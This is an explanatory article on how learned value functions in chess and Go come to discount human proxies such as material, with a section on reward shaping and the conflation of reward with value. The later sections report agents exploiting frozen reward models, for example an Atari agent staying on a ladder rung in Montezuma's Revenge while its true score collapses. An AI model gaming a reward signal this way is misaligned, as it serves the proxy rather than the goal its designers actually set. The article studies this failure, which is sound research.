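# How learned value functions come to discount human proxies: evidence from chess and Go

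## Proxies, rewards and value functions in chess and Go

A program that plays chess or Go needs a way to judge a position before the game is over. In the older method, people write a formula that adds up features of the board that usually go with winning, such as the pieces each side has left. In the newer method, a program plays millions of games against itself and fits its own estimate of the outcome to the results. The features in the human formula are proxies, measurable things that people score because they usually lead to the real goal of winning. Researchers have compared the two methods to find out when and how a learned estimate comes to give a proxy less weight than people do. Board games suit this question because the goal is exact and the proxies are easy to count.

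### A sacrifice that loses material and wins the game

Chess players conventionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and call a side's total, which leaves out the king, its material. In Paris in 1858, the American master Paul Morphy played White against the Duke of Brunswick and Count Isouard, two amateurs who chose Black's moves together. After Black's fifteenth move, White had a queen, a rook, a bishop and seven pawns, for 24 points of material, and Black had a queen, a rook, a bishop, a knight and five pawns, for 25.

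Morphy then put his queen on a square where the black knight could take it. The move gave check, and taking the queen was Black's only legal reply. White was now ten points behind, 15 to 25. On the next move the white rook gave checkmate.

Just after White loses the queen, a material count gives White −10, which is hopeless in most games. An accurate estimate of the result, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, gives White +1. Both numbers are correct because they measure different things, and in most positions they correlate closely enough that the difference doesn't matter.

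Chess players call a sacrifice "sham" when the repayment is forced and quick, as it was here, and "real" when the compensation is slower and less certain. Sham sacrifices are easy for a computer. It looks two moves ahead and finds the mate, so the material count doesn't affect its choice. Real sacrifices are harder because the program is still down a piece and hasn't yet won when it stops looking ahead. Its choice then depends on how it scores an unfinished game.

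### Hand-tuned evaluation

A chess program has to stop its search (looking ahead through possible moves and replies) after a few moves and score the positions it reaches with an approximate formula. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why. In principle, one could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to show whether each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120 lines. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary of all positions would need about 10^43 entries. The matchstick game Nim has a short rule about binary numbers that separates won positions from lost ones exactly, but Shannon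 thought that chess, with its arbitrary and complicated rules, would probably never have one.

Shannon's illustrative formula was

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Here Δ means White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are three kinds of weak pawn. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. A weighted sum of features like this is called a hand-tuned evaluation.

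Just before Morphy's queen sacrifice, the formula's piece terms give −1. Black has one isolated pawn and White has no weak pawns, which adds 0.5. White has 46 legal moves and Black would have 31 if it were Black's turn, which adds 1.5. The pawn and mobility terms therefore move the score two points in the right direction, to +1.0, but this still puts White only about a pawn ahead in a position where White can force mate in two.

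Shannon said that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity", that counterexamples to any of them probably exist, and that his weights of 0.5 and 0.1 were rough guesses. He also restricted the formula to quiet positions, because midway through an exchange one side can be a queen ahead only until the other recaptures. For everything else he relied on search, in which White picks the move that leaves the best score after Black's most damaging reply, and the same reasoning repeats for as many moves as the machine has time for. The formula accounts for checkmate by counting the king as a piece worth 200, more than all the other pieces together.

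Chess programs kept this design for decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it in Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish turned a position s into a list of features φ(s) and scored it with a weighted sum, v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw. The weights w came partly from people and partly from automatic tuning. Before applying the sum, Stockfish played out any pending captures and checks in a short extra search. It searched about 70 million positions a second, but its search still stopped far short of the end of most games.

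The eighth version of Stockfish matters most here, because researchers have used its formula as a stock of ready-made human concepts. A concept, in this literature, is a function of the position that people define and a computer can calculate. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, listed the terms, of which these are the main ones:

| Term | What raises or lowers the score |
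|---|---|
| Material | A set value for each piece, which changes between middle game and endgame |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, for example a bonus for two bishops over a bishop and a knight |
| Mobility | The number of squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces bearing on squares near the king, and the shelter that pawns give it |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, and pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable |
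| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with a larger bonus the closer they are to promotion |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in the centre of a side's own half |

Other terms cover pawn structure and the placement of each type of piece. For each term, Stockfish subtracts Black's score from White's and blends middle-game and endgame values according to the stage of the game. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) gives the rough sizes of the terms in a later version of this formula, which Stockfish kept alongside NNUE, a small neural network that can replace it. Material can reach thousands of centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), king safety and passed pawns can reach hundreds, and the other terms are typically smaller.

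An entry in that table captures only part of a player's understanding. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) pointed out that a skilled player's concepts are subtle and complex, and that a programmer has to reduce them to their simplest form. For example, "my pieces have freedom" becomes a count of squares. A learned estimate that departs from the count may therefore be further from the player's idea or closer to it.

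### Reward, value function and AlphaZero's training loop

A reward is the signal that training pushes an agent to maximise. A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward from a given position. AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, receives a reward z only at the end of the game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its value function therefore estimates the average result from a position s, v ≈ E[z | s]. If a position leads to a win 60% of the time, a draw 30% and a loss 10%, its value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This average depends on who plays the rest of the game, which in AlphaZero's case is AlphaZero on both sides.

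Stockfish's hand-tuned score and AlphaZero's learned value are in different units. In their match between the two programs, Silver and colleagues had Stockfish resign once its score had stayed at −900 centipawns, the value of a queen, for ten consecutive moves. AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%.

Training runs in a loop:

1. The network starts with random parameters. It takes in the board and returns two outputs. The policy output p gives a probability for each possible move. The value output v is a single number between −1 and +1.
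2. The program plays a game against itself, which is self-play. Before each move it runs 800 simulations. Each simulation steps down the tree of possible continuations and prefers moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy output rates as likely, and that have led to high values so far. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into the moves that led there.
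3. The search returns a new set of move probabilities, π, in which a move counts for more the more often the simulations visited it. The program picks its move from π.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z.
5. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².
6. The updated network plays the next games.

The middle term of the loss pulls the policy output towards the moves that search preferred, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The first term makes v a value function. For a given position, the average of (z − v)² equals the variance of z plus (E[z] − v)². The network cannot change the variance, so this term is lowest when v equals the average result. In chess, training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each and used 44 million games.

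Material does not appear in that loss, so capturing or losing a queen matters only if it changes the result. If Morphy's game had come up in self-play, every position in it, including the one where White is ten points down, would have had the same target of +1 from White's side. Silver and colleagues listed all the knowledge of the game that they gave AlphaZero: a board-shaped input and output, the rules, the typical number of legal moves (to scale random exploration), and a maximum game length. The input shows where each type of piece stands, so the network can in effect count pieces, but it does not include their values. If the network's value output rises with an extra rook, that is because sides with an extra rook won more often in self-play.

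In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program played only 20% of self-play games to the end. In the rest, a side resigned once the value output put its expected score at 5% or less. Some results in the training data were therefore the network's own estimates, which qualifies the claim that only results count. A side with a large material deficit and a hidden resource could in principle resign before finding it, though the 20% of games without resignation leave room to correct such errors.

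Chess programs learned parts of their evaluation functions well before AlphaZero, but usually only the weights. Silver and colleagues mention Beal and Smith, who started from random piece values and adjusted them through self-play, and a program called Meep, which learned weights for hand-made features and beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. People still chose what those programs measured. AlphaZero had no hand-chosen features in its evaluation, yet DeepMind (2018) reported that familiar human themes such as king safety and pawn structure appeared in its play.

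### Go: territory, influence and score margin

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns either placing a stone of their colour on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 by 19, or passing. Stones never move. The liberties of a stone, or of a connected group of stones of one colour, are the empty points next to it. A stone or group that loses its last liberty comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which AlphaZero used, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White moves second and normally gets a fixed number of points in compensation, including a half point to prevent ties.

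Human Go players judge positions partly by territory, influence and score margin. Territory is the area a side has enclosed or can expect to enclose. Strong stones facing open space provide influence, which earns no points yet but gives an advantage in whatever happens there later. Score margin is the number of points by which a side wins or loses, and players estimate it throughout the game. According to the encyclopedia article *Evaluation function*, evaluations for Go included territory and influence, along with the number of prisoners and the life and death of groups, meaning whether a group can avoid capture. These formulas never worked as well for Go as Stockfish's did for chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states that no scientist found successful heuristics, and that programs had to learn the knowledge from game records or from self-play.

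Score margin in Go is more closely tied to winning than material is in chess. A chess player can checkmate with almost nothing left on the board, whereas the Go player with the positive margin at the end has won by definition. But AlphaZero's reward does not depend on the size of the margin. For example, one move might win by half a point for certain, while another wins by 20.5 points four times in five and loses by 10.5 otherwise. The second move has a higher expected margin, 14.3 points against 0.5, but a lower value, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 against 1.

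### Instrumental and terminal value

Philosophers say that something has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent values it only for what it leads to. Shannon called checkmate the "ultimate goal" of chess. On this view, material has only instrumental value. A rook is worth having because it helps to give mate or prevent it.

Holding the chance of winning fixed while changing the amount of material separates the two. For example, White may be certain to win each of two endgames but have a spare queen in only one. If material matters only as a means to winning, the spare queen adds nothing, and an exact value function returns +1 for both positions. Shannon's formula scores the position with the spare queen nine points higher. The people who wrote such formulas cared about material as a means, but the arithmetic leaves out that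 reason and adds nine points for a queen whether or not it affects the result.

Material matters to AlphaZero's reward only as a means to winning, but the network may not have learned to value it that way. The reward determines what training reinforces, and the imperfect network that results might well score the spare queen a little higher. A strong link between material and the value output wouldn't show that the network values material for its own sake, since a network that valued it only as a means would still give higher values, on average, to the side with more of it.

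### Four meanings of "discounting a proxy"

To discount a proxy is to give it less weight than the human formula does. This is unrelated to the discount factor that some learning methods apply to later rewards. People use the phrase for at least four different findings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The simplest form of discounting is a smaller average weight on the proxy. Value regression estimates this weight by fitting a weighted sum of human concepts to the network's value output. McGrath and colleagues used the form v̂ = tanh(wᵀc + b), where c is the list of concept values and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to +1. Centipawns and expected results are different units, so the raw size of a weight means little. Ratios between weights are more useful, such as whether a knight is still worth three pawns. The weights also depend on which positions and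 which other concepts are included in the fit. For example, a side with more pieces usually has more moves, so the fit divides credit between material and mobility.

A weight can also depend on context. A network's value output might rise by 0.2 for each extra pawn when the kings are safe and not at all when they are exposed. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the average is 0.1, and a simple regression would not distinguish this network from one that adds 0.1 everywhere, even though only the first ignores material when an attack is under way. The contrast with hand-tuned formulas is one of degree, since they also use some context. Stockfish, for example, changes its piece values as the game goes on. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 journal version of the AlphaZero work, Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero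 had a "more fluid, context-dependent positional evaluation" than rule-based programs, because in several games it gave up pieces for long-term advantage. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. Search and the network chose those moves together, so the sacrifices do not show how much the value output contributed.

Other findings concern what information the network contains, rather than how much weight it gives that information. To look for a concept, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the network's internal activations. They usually choose a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of those activations and may miss information that is there. McGrath and colleagues gave a hypothetical example in which one set of activations marks the square where the enemy queen can be captured. A probe that may use only a few activations will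 pick the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest. Researchers could use a more powerful probe, but it may learn to work out the concept by itself, and its success is then weak evidence about the network. Pálsson noted this problem in reviewing a dispute that researchers have not settled.

Finally, the information may be absent. If two positions differ in material but produce identical activations at some layer, no probe can recover the difference from that layer. Each layer computes only from the one before, so information about the board that is lost at one layer cannot be restored later. In practice, absence is hard to distinguish from an awkward encoding. McGrath and colleagues found that their probes read certain concepts less well from late layers than from early ones, and they left both explanations open. Even when information is truly absent from a late layer, it may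 still strongly affect the value output. For example, an early layer may compute the piece count and a middle layer may use it to estimate who is winning, after which the count itself can disappear.

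## Theory: when a learned value function keeps or drops a proxy

The squared-error term in AlphaZero's loss is smallest when the value output equals the average result, and it doesn't refer to material. The network can still give material a large weight, a small one or none, depending mostly on what else it has learned to recognise.

### How one feature takes weight from another

Suppose a network reduces every position to a few features, f, and computes the position's value from them. It minimises its squared error by giving each combination of features the average result of the positions that share it, v(f) = E[z | f], where z is the game's result. A proxy therefore keeps weight only to the extent that it improves the prediction made from the other features in f.

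Take a simplified game without draws, in which a position has just two features: whether White is ahead in material and whether White's king is safe. White's chances of winning are:

| | King safe | King unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead in material | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Not ahead | 0.7 | 0.1 |

White's king is safe in 80% of the positions with a material lead and in 20% of those without one. A network that represents only material has to average over king safety. White wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 of the time with a lead and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 of the time without one, so the lead appears to be worth 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56.

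Once the network also represents king safety, it compares safe kings with safe kings and unsafe with unsafe. The lead is now worth 0.20 in both columns. The other 0.36 came from king safety all along: a safe king adds 0.60 to the chance of winning, safe kings are 60 percentage points more common among positions with a lead, and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. Material has lost almost two thirds of its weight, though the agent's goal never changed. (On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, all these gaps double.)

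Training reaches this point by correcting prediction errors. A network that has learned only about material predicts 0.78 or 0.22. When White is ahead with an unsafe king, the prediction is 0.48 too high. When White is ahead with a safe king, it is 0.12 too low. These errors cancel over all positions with a lead, so they don't change the weight on material. But the predictions are too low whenever the king is safe and too high whenever it is unsafe, so the network can improve by putting some weight on king safety. As that weight grows, the network starts to overrate positions with a lead, because most of them have safe kings, and the errors then push the material weight down. The weights settle at 0.20 for material and 0.60 for king safety.

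Animals show a related effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts an experiment that Kamin published in 1969. Rats first learned that a noise came before a shock, and then received the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. When the light later came on alone, the rats showed no fear of it. The noise already predicted the shock, so there was no prediction error to teach them about the light. In 1972, Rescorla and Wagner turned this into a learning rule in which each change in the prediction is proportional to the gap between the outcome and the prediction.

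Kamin's result also suggests how a proxy might keep too much weight. In the second stage, the noise and the light always came together, so the rats had no evidence for dividing the credit between them, and the cue they had learned first kept all of it. Similarly, if a material lead and a safe king always occurred together in self-play, a network that had learned about material first could keep crediting material. In the simplified game, the two features disagree in 20% of positions, and training on those positions corrects the weight on material.

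Extra features can also raise a proxy's weight. Suppose players usually win material by neglecting their kings, so that the king is safe in only 20% of positions with a lead and in 80% of those without. The chances in the table stay the same. White now wins 42% of the time with a lead and 58% without, so a network that represents only material gives the lead a weight of −0.16. Representing king safety as well raises the weight to 0.20. Whether extra features raise or lower the weight on material depends on how they correlate with material in the games the network plays.

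A human formula that scores each feature separately can count the same advantage twice. With the original percentages, and a material lead in half of all positions, such a formula would score a lead at 0.56 and a safe king at 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. These add up to 1.28, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities; the true difference between the best case and the worst is 0.80. A learned evaluation that gave material less weight than this formula would only be correcting the double count. An ordinary weighted sum also corrects it if someone fits both weights together, which gives 0.20 for material and 0.60 for a safe king. A neural network's advantage over a weighted sum is that it can use features nobody listed and weights that change with context.

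### What a network can afford to represent

A network can't represent every feature, and a feature that is hard to compute uses parameters that could represent others. In the simplified game, we score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and again assume a material lead in half of all positions. A network that represents neither material nor king safety has an average squared error of 0.250. The error is 0.172 with material alone, 0.120 with king safety alone, and 0.114 with both. Adding material therefore reduces the error by 0.078 if the network lacks king safety, but by only 0.006 if it already represents king safety. The second reduction is about a twelfth of the first, although material's weight falls only from 0.56 to 0.20.

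Now give each feature a cost in the same units as the error, as a crude stand-in for limited capacity. The best choice for the network is whichever set of features has the lowest total of error and cost:

| Cost of material | Cost of king safety | Features worth representing | Weight on a material lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.100 | Material only | 0.56 |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | King safety only | 0 |
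| 0.001 | 0.010 | Both | 0.20 |

If king safety takes a lot of capacity to compute, a small network relies on material and gives it too much weight. If king safety takes no more capacity than material, the network can drop material, because including it would reduce the error by only 0.006, too little to justify the capacity it uses. If material takes even less capacity, the network includes it again, but with a smaller weight than in the first case. Greater capacity tends to reduce the credit a proxy gets for the effects of other features, but it also lets the network keep proxies that help only a little.

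The network in the middle row never computes material, but its value output averages 0.43 higher in positions with a material lead because those positions more often have safe kings. A regression of that output on material alone would therefore assign a substantial weight to a feature the network does not use.

In chess, material is among the easiest features to compute. It is a weighted sum of AlphaZero's input, whereas king safety depends on combinations of attackers, defenders and pawns. Material also predicts a good deal that other simple features miss. Almost any network should keep a proxy with both properties and give it the most weight early in training, when the network has learned little else. The regressions on AlphaZero's value output can test this.

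At the other extreme, a network with unlimited capacity could learn the value of every position separately. The material count would then add no information, because the board already determines it, and the same would be true of king safety. For such a network, "the weight of material" has no meaning until someone chooses which other concepts to hold fixed and which positions to average over.

### How search reduces reliance on a proxy

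During play, a proxy affects the choice of move through the lines that search leaves unfinished. Suppose half of AlphaZero's simulations from a position reach the end of the game, and the other half stop at positions where the network adds 0.20 to its value estimate for a material lead. The lead then adds 0.10 to the average value, but it would add nothing if all the simulations reached the end.

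*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that AlphaZero plays much better with search than its trained network alone. It attributes the difference to long lookahead, which it says corrects the inevitable imperfections of the network's evaluation.

This correction has limits. The economics survey cites a 1965 result by Blackwell for problems with a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Each further step of exact lookahead multiplies the largest possible error in the values by γ. At γ = 0.9, ten steps reduce it to about 35% of its original size. Chess programs such as AlphaZero do not discount, so γ is 1 and the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Lookahead helps in chess because particular lines reach something decisive, like the mate in Morphy's game.

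Suppose the network overrates a spare queen, and White still has that queen in every position where the search stops. The search then passes the whole error back to the starting position, but this doesn't affect the choice of move because every move looks better by the same amount. The error does harm when one line keeps the queen and another gives it up in a real sacrifice, for an attack that succeeds only beyond the search's reach.

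Search also affects what the network learns, because AlphaZero trains on the results of games it plays using search. If search makes the program better at finishing attacks, it wins more often from attacking positions. The network then learns a higher value for those positions, even when the attacker has less material.

### Paying for a proxy without changing the aim

So far the reward has been the result of the game. That reward comes late and a beginner seldom gets it, so people often add rewards for progress to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A chess programmer might reward the agent for winning material.

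A carelessly designed bonus for progress can lead an agent to repeat the rewarded steps without reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of a simulated bicycle. Their agent was rewarded whenever it headed for the goal and not penalised when it turned back, so it kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's smaller example, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. Without the bonus, one step forward and one step back give a total of −2. With it they give 1, so an agent that repeats them for long enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

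The 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and pays

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′. In Klassen's example, Φ rises by 3 with each place on the way to the goal. A step forward then earns 3, a step back loses 3, and going back and forth costs 2 again.

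The reason it works in general is that the bonuses cancel. Along a path of T steps their discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ is zero in all final positions, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot influence. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds a useful clarification: single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but no agent can raise its total by looping.

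The effect on the learned values follows from one line of algebra. Let Q(s, a) be the reward to expect after action a in state s if the agent plays as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the immediate reward and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

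This is the same equation with the bonus added to the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. An agent that learns from the shaped reward therefore learns Q − Φ. Every action in a given state loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The optimal value of the state becomes V − Φ. If a position is worth V = 0.6 and the potential is Φ = 0.5, the agent learns 0.1, which is the original value minus the proxy.

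Morphy's game illustrates this. Suppose Φ is 0.05 for each point of White's material advantage, with no discounting. White is one point behind before the queen sacrifice, so Φ is −0.05, and it falls to −0.50 after Black takes the queen. White is certain to win throughout, so V is 1 in both positions. An agent trained on the shaped reward learns values of 1.05 before the capture and 1.50 after it. Losing the queen therefore raises the learned value by 0.45, which exactly offsets the 0.45 penalty from the bonus.

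Fitting that agent's value output to material would give a weight 0.05 per point lower than for an agent trained on results alone, and a negative weight in positions like Morphy's. It would be wrong to infer from this weight that the agent dislikes material, or from the reward alone that it wants material for its own sake. Differences between the values of moves are a safer guide. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that state values and action values both shift by −Φ(s), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Whether anyone can infer an agent's goals from its values is a harder question.

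*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the ordering of policies stays the same even when the potential Φ is wrong, provided that Φ is zero in final positions. If it is not zero there, the ordering can change. Suppose White can either mate at once while ten points behind or play a riskier line that wins nine times in ten and loses otherwise. The riskier line leaves White ten points ahead whether it wins or loses. With the potential of the final position added to the result, the immediate mate scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the riskier line scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The riskier line now scores higher, although it wins less often, because the bonus rewards finishing with more material.

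*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the theorem to games with several players. It proves that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that their form is necessary as well as sufficient. Any other added reward, apart from rescaling the original, may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the problem.

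Intermediate goals fit into this scheme. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's experiments, an agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the final square. The potential rose with the number of flags already collected. The agent learned substantially faster and did not come to prefer flags to the goal. The ideal potential would be V itself, and the learned value would then be zero everywhere. A regression on this learned value function would give every concept a weight of zero, even though the agent played perfectly.

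### A reward that treats means as ends

*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), uses chess as the easy case because anyone can write down its goal. In most other tasks, people have to guess the reward or learn it from someone's choices, and they tend to reward states that merely lead to something good.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this the conflation of reward and value. They write r for the true reward, which expresses what the person wants for its own sake, and V* for the relative value of a state, the extra reward (above the long-run average) that an agent can expect from there if it plays optimally. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if

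c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some c > 0, some constant k and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount everywhere doesn't change which policies it favours. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the agent receives the value of a state as if it were reward.

One might expect a little conflation to do little harm, or even to help, since the agent would be drawn to states that people have good reason to like. Marklund and colleagues refute this with an example that has three states:

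- The common state has reward 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step and then reaches the instrumental state.
- The instrumental state has reward −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
- The terminal state (their name for the goal, which does not end the process) has a large reward M. The agent always goes from there back to the common state.

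The agent should maximise its average reward per step. Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve.

If the reward of the instrumental state changes from −1 to 1 and everything else stays the same, an agent that keeps moving earns 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental state earns 1 per step, so training on the proxy reward favours stopping. Under the true reward, however, stopping there earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

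| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the instrumental state | 1 | −1 |

The proxy reward of 1 is still only a twentieth of the reward at the goal. The degree of conflation, β, is about 0.10, and any β above roughly 0.06 would make stopping the best policy here. The threshold is low because the instrumental state has a high value. Relative to the common state, it is worth 18.6, compared with 19.8 for the terminal state. Mixing even a small share of that value into the reward outweighs the true reward of −1.

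Theorem 1 shows that, within this example, the policy that maximises the proxy reward earns −1 per step for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, once M is large enough and ε small enough. For β of at least 0.1, the proof requires M above 900 and ε below 0.033, but these bounds are loose. With the numbers given earlier, the failure already occurs at M = 20.

The same bonus does no harm when given as a potential. Raising the reward from −1 to 1 adds 2 for every step the agent spends in the instrumental state. If the potential Φ is instead 2 in that state and 0 elsewhere, without discounting, the agent gains 2 on entering, loses 2 on leaving and gets nothing extra for staying. A full round still earns 19 and staying still earns −1 per step, so the agent moves on.

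This also explains a finding by Knox and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss in the AAAI 2026 version of their paper. A reward equal to the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), keeps the optimal policies optimal, whereas a reward equal to V* can make them suboptimal. The advantage is the expected value of the true reward after shaping with Φ = V*, so Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers it. But Knox and colleagues also found that agents did badly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

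Theorem 2 shows how conflation can arise unintentionally. In a common method of reward learning, people see pairs of short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer, and a program fits a reward that explains their choices. The method assumes that people judge each stretch by its total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state where the stretch ends, as a chess player would when comparing two captures.

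Two single steps from the same state share that state's reward, so only the values of the states they lead to can affect the choice between them. If one of those states is worth 2 more than the other, the model predicts that people will choose the step leading to it 88% of the time. The program has no term for value, so it can match the 88% only by setting that state's reward 2 higher than the other's. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. At ε = 0.01, an agent that optimises the learned reward gets stuck whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

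Marklund and colleagues say a task is sensitive to conflation when it has both high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and high-value states with well below average reward that it can visit often. They have proved the result only for the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real tasks.

Chess partly meets the conditions. A player can win only once per game, while a material lead can last for many moves. Suppose a program playing White receives a reward of 0.01 for every move it makes while a queen ahead. If it can safely delay mate, it gets a higher total reward by shuffling its pieces for forty moves, which adds 0.40, before mating. The rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move limits this delay, whereas nothing limits the agent in the three-state example. A reward given at the end of the game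 is less dangerous because delay does not multiply it, but it can still lead a program to give up winning chances for points. KataGo, a Go program, accepts a small trade-off of this kind by including score in what its search maximises.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Marklund and colleagues take an empirical example from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents learned from an expert's recorded games and from a reward model, a network fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons according to the true score, and in some runs people did.

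The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In the games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The predicted reward from the frozen models kept rising while the real score collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. A video from the study shows that the frozen model's reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, and that the agent then stays on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues interpret this as conflation because the ladder is a means to the key, but the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely and cannot keep collecting the key.

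The behaviour matches the three-state example closely, but its cause probably differs from the one in Theorem 2, which is that people look ahead when they choose. The frozen models seem to have come from runs in which a program compared clips by counting the points in each, without looking ahead. Ibarz and colleagues suggest instead that comparing whole clips doesn't reveal exactly when the points came, so the model can assign reward at slightly the wrong time, and an agent can exploit that. A clip that ends with the key also shows the approach to it, so the model could assign some of the reward to the approach, which is only a means of reaching the key.

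The runs with human judges come closer to the theorem. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Hitting the ball and staying alive are both sensible ways to get a high score, but the judges' preferences made them rewards in themselves.

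Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When comparisons continued during training, the agent's new exploits appeared in the clips being compared, were rated poorly and stopped earning reward. Updating the reward model fixed the problem, whereas further training against a frozen model only made the agents better at exploiting it.

### Where the proxy enters

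A designer can also put a proxy into a program without changing the reward, either as an extra input or in the values with which learning starts. An extra input, such as a ready-made material count, makes the proxy easier for the network to use, but training can still leave it unused. The argument about average results still applies, so the weight the count keeps depends on how well it helps predict results.

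Starting values are closely linked to shaping. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that store a separate value for every state and action. One receives the shaping bonus, and the other starts instead with Φ added to all its values. Given the same experiences, their values change by the same amount at every step. With V = 0.6 and Φ = 0.5, the learner with the bonus might go from 0 to 0.1 while the other goes from 0.5 to 0.6. If both select actions based on the differences between values, they also select them with the same probabilities.

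Training replaces the initial values of a learner that starts from the proxy with the true ones, but only in states that it visits often enough. A program that starts with piece values will rate the position after a sacrifice poorly, so it may seldom try the sacrifice and may be slow to correct that rating. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are below the true ones, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a neural network, changing one position's value also changes others, so the equivalence may not hold, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it does.

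| Where the proxy enters | Example in chess | Can training remove its influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Input feature | A material count alongside the board | Yes. The weight falls to what the count predicts beyond the other features, which may be nothing. |
| Starting weights | A network that begins by valuing pieces at 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 | Usually, if training visits enough positions where the proxy misleads. The proof covers tables of values, not neural networks. |
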